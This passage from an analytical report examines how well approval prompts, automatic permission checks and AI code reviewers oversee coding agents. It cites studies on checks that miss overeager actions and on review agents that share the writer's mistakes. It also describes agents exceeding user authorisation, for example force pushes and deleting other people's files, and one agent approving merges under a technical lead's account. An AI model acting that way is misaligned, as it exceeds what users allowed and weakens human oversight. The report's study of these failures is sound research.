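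| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The second stage removed most false alarms but also let more overeager actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

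If the errors were independent, a run of 250 actions with a false-block rate of 0.4% would have about a 63% chance of at least one false block. False blocks can also outnumber correct ones when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless actions.

The products reduce this problem by letting the agent continue after a block. If it can't push a change one way, it may find a safer route or ask the developer. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In both products the developer can approve a retry of a blocked action, though in Codex the second agent still reviews it.

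OpenAI reports similarly few blocks. Of the 720 Codex actions that needed permission, Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask in three. In a separate test by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. This measures agreement with people who may not have read the requests closely. Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior.

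Anthropic's engineers examined the overeager actions that their check missed. In most of them, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the check treated this as consent to a force push, which overwrites shared history. The engineers concluded that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Attackers can also try to mislead automatic checks, and both companies warn that theirs can't guarantee safety.

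### When the request leaves out the limits

An independent test suggests that misjudged consent is a much larger problem when requests are vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests left out a limit that the correct answer depended on. In one, a user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files but didn't say to delete only their own.

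During these runs, the three checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues then reran the checks on the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Same, limits stated |
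|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's rate was 54% in the original runs rather than 67% because its decisions vary. Given the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. The percentages are imprecise with so few actions, but the improvement is large for all three products.

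These results don't contradict the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because the two studies define a dangerous action differently. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the task. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's earlier results, so no check could have applied it. The benchmark was also deliberately vague, so everyday rates are probably lower.

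Stronger models didn't stop checks from approving out-of-scope actions. Codex's check approved 77 of 84 such actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. More information about the targets helped only once the limits on the agent were clear. For example, the fact that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the check also has a rule that the agent may not delete colleagues' files.

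A human reviewer can have information that the automatic check lacks. For example, a developer who asks the agent to clear out old test invoices may know that another team's invoices have to stay. That knowledge helps at an approval prompt only if the developer reads the prompt and can tell whose invoices the command will delete. Stating the limit in the request is more reliable because the agent can then use it too. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

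Those sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct. A real developer may forget to mention the other team's invoices. A clarifying question before the work starts could reveal the missing limit, but the study didn't test that.

Codex also made a different kind of mistake in one of the runs with stated limits, where its check approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as medium risk with little authorisation from the user. In nearly all of these approvals, it gave the action's reversibility or small scale as a reason. Being able to undo an action limits the harm if it's wrong, but doesn't mean the user has authorised it. A developer who has said to leave another team's invoices alone doesn't want them deleted, even if someone can restore them.

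### Making the remaining prompts worth reading

An approval prompt is most useful when the developer has information that the automatic check lacks and a mistake would be hard to undo. The migration meets both conditions. A team could let the agent run tests freely in a sandbox, use an automatic check for ordinary commands, and add an ask rule for migrations. The developer would then see few prompts, all for decisions that need a person.

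Many current approval prompts don't give the developer enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of them show a raw command on one line, which is among the least informative formats. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of file damage and similar incidents, of which 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved actions that users had let run without a prompt. A better prompt for the migration would show the name of the database, the number of records that would change and when the team last tested a backup. No experiment has shown how many more mistakes people would catch with such a prompt.

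Agents could also give people better options for answering permission requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach. If a developer refuses a migration because the records should stay as they are, the agent shouldn't try to make the same change with a different script. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. The same risk applies to Hedwig.

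Even a well-designed approval prompt for commands doesn't cover the code the agent writes. In Claude Code's auto mode and in Codex's usual workspace setting, the agent can edit most project files without a prompt or an automatic check. If it writes a rounding rule that overcharges customers by a cent, no safeguard checks that line before it becomes part of the finished change.

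## Reviewing finished changes, and agents that review code

A coding agent usually proposes changes by opening a pull request. The agent has finished the work, but the shared code changes only when someone merges it. This gives someone the chance to notice a mistake, such as a rounding rule that overcharges customers by a cent. But because the review comes after the work is done, rejecting the pull request throws away the whole run if the agent misunderstood the task.

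Bots proposed changes as pull requests before coding agents existed. In a 2020 study of a bot that tidied code without changing its behaviour, developers accepted 10 of its 14 pull requests and left the other four open.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

The largest early record is AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It covers 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to 22 June 2025. They compared the 7,122 agent pull requests that went to popular projects with 6,628 that people had opened in the same projects. The "still open" and "merged, if decided" columns below are calculated from their figures.

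| Author | Merged | Rejected | Still open | Merged, if decided | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% | 17.2 hours |

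Projects merged a smaller share of every agent's pull requests than of people's, but the ranking of the agents depends on which pull requests are counted. Copilot has the lowest share merged, but it ranks above Devin if pull requests that are still open are excluded. Copilot also opens its pull request before finishing the work, so its failed attempts are recorded as pull requests. An agent that opens a pull request only after the developer has seen and liked the result would have a higher acceptance rate with the same quality of code.

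The data are also incomplete. Researchers identify agents' work by traces such as branch names and co-author lines. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that these traces are partial and change quickly. If a developer removes the co-author line from a change that an agent wrote, researchers may count it as human work.

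More recent figures are mostly higher. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) built on AIDev and found that projects had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports merge rates of 81.2% where one person handled an agent's pull request and 80.3% where several did. The samples differ, so the increase doesn't prove that agents improved.

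A rejection doesn't prove that the code was bad, either. Peralta and colleagues read through 353 rejected pull requests to find out why people had closed them:

- **The agent's work failed (35.7%).** Tests failed, for example, or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work.
- **The reason lay in the workflow (31.2%).** Someone had already made the same change, the pull request had gone stale, or it was only a test.
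- **Nobody recorded a reason (33.1%).**

The agent's work was at fault in 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained cases it caused. People had rejected 37% of the pull requests from which the sample came, so roughly 13% to 25% of all those pull requests were rejected for faulty work. Faulty work explained 48% of the rejections for Codex but only 24% for Devin, whose pull requests were more often rejected for workflow reasons.

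HULA, a system that Atlassian built for its own engineers, has them approve a plan before it opens a pull request. According to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, it reads a work item in Jira, the company's task tracker, then creates a plan, writes the code and opens a pull request, with the engineer in control throughout. In a trial with 663 work items, HULA produced plans for 527, and engineers approved 433 of those plans (82%). It wrote code for 376 items, but only 95 of these led to a pull request. Most of the items that dropped out did so after engineers had approved the plan, which suggests that an acceptable plan is a weak guide to whether the code will be acceptable, though some engineers may have dropped good code for other reasons. By the time of Atlassian's announcement, engineers had merged about 900 of HULA's pull requests, while the company submits more than 950,000 pull requests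 a year.

### Merges without a visible review

A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests and found that 79% had no visible feedback or correction. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in another 7.7% a reviewer fixed the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

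Someone may have read an agent's pull request even if GitHub shows no review. The developer who gave the agent its task may have checked every line before merging it. Many small projects also merge people's work without a formal review. In the popular AIDev projects, 75% of people's pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 58% of the agents'.

Other projects review much more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it seems to come from a few very active contributors. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

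Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that at one financial-technology startup, an agent had submitted the only approval for 71 of 263 merges, using the technical lead's account. By contrast, *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) concludes from 29,585 pull requests that agents start the work but people keep the authority to merge.

### Levels for an agent that reviews

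An agent that reviews code can have as much or as little authority as one that writes it. Its authority can range from commenting on a change, at the lowest level, to merging it, at the highest. The agent can raise false alarms and miss faults, and the harm from each kind of error depends on the level.

| What the review agent may do | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The author spends a few minutes on it, and may take later comments less seriously | A person can still find the fault, but may look less carefully because the agent found nothing |
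| Suggest a patch | The author may accept a needless change that breaks something | The same |
| Block a merge | A correct change waits until someone overrides the block | The same |
| Approve | If the agent withholds approval, a person reviews a change that didn't need it | The fault may reach the shared code without a person having read it |
| Merge | The same | The fault reaches the shared code, and perhaps customers, before anyone can object |

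False alarms do the most harm when an agent can block changes, because they can delay an urgent repair. When an agent can approve changes, a false alarm only sends the change to the person who would have reviewed it anyway, but a missed problem can let the change through without human review. A team should therefore set an agent that can approve changes to flag problems more readily than one that only comments, because a setting that keeps comments few and useful would let too many problems through.

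GitHub has recently moved Copilot up this scale. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request seems ready to approve, and administrators can let Copilot give the approval itself. The option is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for one repository at a time, so it can suit a company even though many developers in the Microsoft survey wanted to keep code review for themselves. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could also review pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent.

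### How many bugs review agents find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on bugs that people had already confirmed. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In about half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge. In the rest, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the pull request that introduced it. The agent reviews the original change without being told that it contains a bug and lists its findings in order of severity. Three other models then judge whether any finding describes the known bug.

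| Model | Findings per review | Bug is the first finding | Bug is among the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

The newer model is better, but part of the gain comes from listing nearly three times as many findings. If a developer reads only the first finding, the improvement is 6 percentage points instead of 24. The benchmark results also don't include how many of the other findings were false alarms, so they can't show whether a longer list is worth reading.

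In the runs that Yang, He and colleagues analysed, agents opened the file with the bug 96% of the time and commented on that file 80% of the time, but identified the bug only 56% of the time. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reader can't see from the changed lines alone. Such bugs were more common in two large company repositories, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

Human reviewers were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. In the open-source projects, people had caught 50% of the known bugs before merging, and adding the best agent's findings would have raised the total to 82%. The 50% partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, which leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

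Finding a bug is useful only if the developer acts on the comment. Yang, He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Umut Cihan and others of 4,335 pull requests in industry. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. They also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. One explanation is that the comments drew their attention to code the model had already examined and away from the rest.

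### One agent writes and another reviews

Suppose the writing agent leaves a bug in 10% of its changes and the reviewing agent misses 28% of bugs, as the best one did in the benchmark. Then 2.8% of changes reach the shared code with a bug if the reviewer's misses are independent of the writer's mistakes, but all 10% do if the reviewer always shares the misunderstanding that led to the bug. The value of the reviewing agent depends on where the actual rate falls between these two figures.

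Two agents can make the same error because they use the same model or models with similar training, or because they read the same misleading text. In one of the benchmark's tasks, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, the code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved it. In another task, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

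The billing program could fail in the same way. If the writing agent assumes the company wants to repair the invalid records and says so in its description, a reviewer that sees only the pull request will check whether the repair works. It has no reason to ask whether the developer wanted the records deleted.

Some evidence comes from combining several reviewers. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the known bugs. If three such reviewers made independent errors, at least one of them would find 92%. Yang, He and colleagues had an agent merge three separate reviews into one:

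| Reviews combined | Bug is among the first five findings |
|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% |
| Three by different models | 60% |

Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because the agent that merged the reviews may have thrown out some correct findings. But using different models did not help, which is evidence against the common idea that a team can get an independent check by buying its second agent from another company. That evidence is limited, since two of the three models came from OpenAI.

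The agent's errors overlapped less with people's. Claude Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent caught 82% of the bugs, close to the 86% they would have caught if their errors had been fully independent.

None of this directly tests whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. The benchmark's changes go back to 2015, so people wrote many of them. The question matters because agents often review work from the same company's products. In AIDev, Copilot's reviewer wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan worry that a coding agent and a reviewer from the same company will overlook the same faults, but they didn't measure this.

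The more promising way to make the reviewer's errors independent of the writer's is to give the reviewer different evidence. It could read the developer's original request before the writer's description, write its own tests from that request, or run the program. Agents in the benchmark spent only 8% of their turns running code, but this sometimes revealed problems that reading the code could not. For a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 ran the new code on nine archived pages and reported that it worked on only two.

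### Merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Human review takes time even when it finds nothing. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a bug, and people and the best agent catch bugs at the rates in the benchmark. The agent alone would miss 14 bugs, and adding a human reviewer would reduce that to nine. If each human review takes five minutes, the team spends 83 hours to catch five more bugs, or about 16 hours per bug. That is worthwhile for the code that calculates customers' bills, but probably not for a spelling mistake in a help page.

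This is the reasoning behind proposals to base code review on risk. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval with an agent's sign-off, except for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally accountable. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents taking a position on the future of pull requests. Only one called for abolishing both pull requests and human review, while 20 supported keeping the pull request as the unit of work.

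Meta already merges many changes this way. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. When an agent makes a change from one of Meta's prepared prompts, such as a prompt for removing unused code, RADAR handles it as follows:

1. It checks the prompt's record. In the past 60 days, changes from that prompt must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them.
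2. It applies fixed rules, which exclude open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law, among other things.
3. It computes a risk score. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. A prompt with a strong record can merge changes from the safest 50%, and others only from the safest 20%.
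4. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. RADAR waits for a set time, during which a person can reject the change, and then merges it.

The last step is a timed veto, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which neither Claude Code nor Codex offers for commands. It makes more sense for finished changes because a short delay does little harm once the work is done. But it offers no protection if nobody looks at the change during the delay.

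By default, people can merge code they wrote before anyone reviews it only if the change is among the safest 5%. Someone reviews it afterwards, though changes that pass a stricter set of checks can skip that review too.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Meta also relaxed one risk threshold, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and reports that this did not reduce safety.

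These ratios show that RADAR is good at choosing safe changes, but not that it reviews them as well as a person would, because the other changes were riskier to begin with. To illustrate the risk score, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. At that accuracy, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anybody reviews either. The reported rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including those it passed on to people. For a fair test, Meta could send a random sample of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the incident rates of the two groups.

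The time saved is also hard to judge. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spend in review, which is easier to interpret, but both figures compare different kinds of changes.

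### Twice as many pull requests, with no more of them reverts

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a company that shifted much of its review to AI, at first without such careful selection. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

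| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests were approved this way, so the number of such approvals grew with the total.

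Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Within two weeks of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is a fair reading, but reverts are a narrow measure of quality.

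**Developers repair many faults without reverting.** If customers complain about the extra cent four months later, a developer will correct the rounding rule in a new pull request rather than revert the original change, because other code will depend on it by then. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI. Reverts rose to 1.4 times their level without AI, and bug fixes to 2.6 times. The data can't show whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that when agents on GitHub refer to their own earlier pull requests, 68% of the references are corrective.

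**Rapid growth makes the revert rate look lower.** Suppose a team always reverts 2% of its changes one month after merging them. If it merges 100 changes in March and 300 in April, it makes two reverts in April, which is less than 1% of the changes merged that month. The company grew more gradually, so growth lowered its figure by less.

**People only revert faults they have found.** Human reviewers commented on a much smaller share of the code than before. If people find fewer faults when they read less, worse review can itself keep the revert rate low.

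**Some damage has no single cause to undo.** Reverts would never reveal the three diverging copies of the leap-year rule or developers' weaker understanding of code they merged without reading it properly.

The company could learn more by tracing each bug fix back to the pull request that introduced the fault, as Yang, He and colleagues did to build their benchmark. It could then compare how often faults came from changes that a person had commented on and from those approved without comment or reviewed only by AI, accounting for the changes' size and type.

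## Do intermediate levels reduce errors?

To find out whether the level of automation affects errors, researchers have to assign the levels and compare the results. Tracing bug fixes back to pull requests would show which changes go wrong, but not whether the level of automation caused the errors, because teams review risky changes more closely than safe ones. Human-factors researchers have run such experiments with simulated control tasks since the 1990s, and a few experiments now do something similar with language-model agents.

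These experiments measure three outcomes, which discussions of automation often merge:

- **Errors in routine work.** The automation is doing what its designers intended. How many mistakes do the person and the machine make between them?
- **Errors when the automation is wrong.** The agent writes a faulty leap-year rule. Does the developer notice?
- **Recovery after a failure.** The agent is unavailable, or its work has broken the billing program, and the developer has to take over. How quickly and how well do they manage?

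A level can improve one of these and worsen another, so a result about recovery is weak evidence of how many faulty rules a developer will approve.

### Moving boxes and sudden failures

The hope that intermediate levels would help comes largely from Endsley and Kiris's 1995 paper, which introduced the five-level scale. In their experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, until the system failed. Those who had worked with more automation then took longer to decide what to do next and understood the situation less well. These losses were smaller for people who had worked at intermediate levels. Endsley and Kiris attributed the losses to the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

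*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the assumption that a medium degree of automation would speed up work and reduce workload while keeping people involved enough to take over. The paper calls the evidence for this "somewhat mixed".

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels of their taxonomy on 30 university students. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes in time and lost points for those that got through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

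Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening. The results depended on the measure:

| Measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with in normal operation | The person plans and chooses, and the computer helps carry out the choice | Fully manual work, and levels where person and computer plan together |
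| Boxes missed in normal operation | The computer suggests options, or shares in suggesting them, and carries out the choice | Fully manual work |
| Recovery after a failure | The person carries out actions one at a time | The person or computer queues up actions in advance |
| Understanding of priorities and progress | The computer makes or shares the choice | The person makes the choice alone |

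No level did best on everything. "Batch processing", in which the person decides what to do and the computer does it, was among the best levels for normal operation but among the worst for recovery after the computer stopped. Kaber and Endsley attribute the poor recovery to people thinking about the actions they had queued rather than the boxes in front of them.

A developer works at roughly this level when they work out the leap-year fix and have the agent type it. The experiment suggests that making the decisions may not prepare the developer well enough for when something goes wrong, because people also seem to learn about the state of the system by carrying the decisions out.

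The results on understanding also go against the simple theory. Students understood the task better when the computer made or shared the choice, probably because they had more time to look at the screen. Sharing the choice, the closest level in the taxonomy to an approval prompt, did not significantly change performance compared with leaving it to the person or the computer alone.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports a trade-off as its main result. Automation helped people most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who no longer carried out actions themselves recovered less well. Planning options jointly was worse than leaving the planning to either the person or the computer.

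Thirty people is a small group for comparing ten levels, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. In every failure, the computer stopped helping and the student had to carry on without it, so the experiment measured routine work and recovery, but not whether people notice wrong advice.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reported a result more favourable to intermediate automation in a military task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and their tracking errors were highest when they did everything by hand. Partial automation therefore kept pilots more alert than full automation did, but faster responses on a monitoring task don't show that they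 made fewer wrong decisions about targets.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with Huiyang Li. It covered 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Degree combines the level of automation with the stage of the task it supports, so a system that chooses an action has a higher degree than one that only analyses information.

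The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that every step up in automation brought a higher result, and −1 that every step up brought a lower one.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | 0.51 |
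| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result was borderline, and two of the 11 studies of situation awareness found that more automation improved it.

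The correlations show only the direction of each effect, not its size. A study in which automation doubled the number of errors would count the same as one in which it added a few, provided both differences were statistically significant. The correlations therefore can't be used to calculate how many more faults a developer would let through at level 7 than at level 5.

The table also has no row for errors people make when the automation is wrong, the outcome that matters most for reviewing an agent's code. The meta-analysis did include some of these errors, such as following bad advice or overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. But it treated them as signs of poor situation awareness and averaged them with questionnaire and quiz scores, which measure something else.

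One result suggests that the risk rises when a system goes from only analysing information to also recommending or choosing an action. Six of the studies compared these two kinds of system, and the correlation was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure apparently comes from only two studies, as the others didn't measure recovery.

If the boundary is real, approval prompts are on the wrong side of it. An agent that proposes a new leap-year rule and waits for approval has already chosen the action, just like an agent that applies the rule without asking. Approval lets the developer reject the choice, but it doesn't make them do the reasoning that would prepare them to take over.

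The meta-analysis also gives reason to doubt that a middle level is best. On average, each step up in automation brought some benefit in routine work and some risk when the automation failed. The advice that followed was limited to cases where taking over by hand matters a great deal, in which people should keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

### Licensed crews in a control-room simulator

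Nearly all of this evidence came from simplified tasks, and in 14 of the 18 studies the participants were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic test procedures with a computerised system that could take over more or less of the work.

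Neither the predicted costs nor the expected reduction in workload appeared. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and crews dealt with failures about equally well at every level. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions from simple tasks. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should therefore build principles from studies of real settings instead of deducing performance from a model.

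Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- **The wrong thing failed.** A valve in the plant failed to close, but the system that guided the crews through the procedure kept working.
- **The awareness measure was too general.** It tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.
- **The crews reported the problem themselves.** Their own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher levels, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
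- **The groups were small.** With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference in how they handled failures.
- **Routine performance was missing.** Without it, nobody could compare the benefit in normal work with the cost at failure.

The first objection is the most serious. Help that keeps working should make it easier to deal with a broken valve, so this result doesn't show what happens when the help itself breaks. In software, a working agent can help a developer find out why the billing program's server ran out of disk space, but if the agent's own migration has corrupted the invoices, the developer has to doubt the agent they would normally ask for help.

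Still, the reply doesn't show that the lumberjack effect exists in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. Crews with years of training may also retain enough knowledge of the plant to make up for what they lose through automation. If so, an experienced developer on a familiar program could handle more automation than a newcomer, at least until that knowledge fades.

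More recent meta-analyses address related questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines studies of how partial automation affects drivers' workload, where they look and what else they do at the wheel. Looking away from the road is a warning sign but not a measure of errors. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pools 87 studies and finds that people with better situation awareness perform moderately better. Awareness is therefore worth measuring, but it is too loosely related to performance to replace counting errors.

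### A copilot against an agent

In *Code with Me or for Me*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week but had never used an agent. Three-quarters of the students had at least three years of professional programming experience.

Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which at the time suggested code and answered questions, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent. The order was random. Each student's two tasks were of the same type: fixing a bug in an existing project, adding a feature to one, or collecting and analysing data from the internet. The researchers chose problems that existing agents hadn't solved alone.

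| Result | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time on a correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Of the 20 students, 12 succeeded with the agent and five with Copilot, an improvement of 35 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few people its true size could be much smaller or larger. The times come only from students who succeeded, so they compare the few who succeeded with Copilot to a larger, partly different group who succeeded with the agent.

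However, 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The average answer also favored Copilot, but the difference was just short of statistical significance, and the students rated their own understanding rather than taking a test. One student said bad suggestions were useful because the errors helped them understand the changes. Another had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file.

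The higher level did better on routine work, but the experiment compared two products that differed in more than who decides. OpenHands could read the whole project, install missing software and run the program. With Copilot, students did this by hand, and one spent about eight minutes getting the environment to work. An agent with the same abilities as OpenHands that asked for approval at every step might have done as well or better, because the student could have caught some of the mistakes behind the 40% of tasks that still went wrong.

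The experiment also stopped when the time was up, so nobody had to repair or extend the code a month later, when a weaker understanding of it would matter most. The students used Claude Sonnet 3.7 through the agent in the spring of 2025. Current agents would probably complete more of these tasks with less help, which would change how many errors are left for a person to catch.

### Approving the plan, the steps or neither

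He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, came closer to isolating the effect of the level of automation. (This is a different He from the one who led the study of doubled pull requests.) They used the same GPT-3.5-based agent throughout and varied only where people could intervene. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. None involved code.

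The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. In a quarter of the cases, roughly, people could do nothing but watch. Others could edit the plan, or approve, correct or replace each action, or do both. Three of the tasks show how much the benefit depended on where the agent went wrong:

| Task | What went wrong without help | Neither | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
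| Exchange currency | The plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent missed one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Plan a trip | The plan was right, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Set an alarm | Usually nothing | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| All six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

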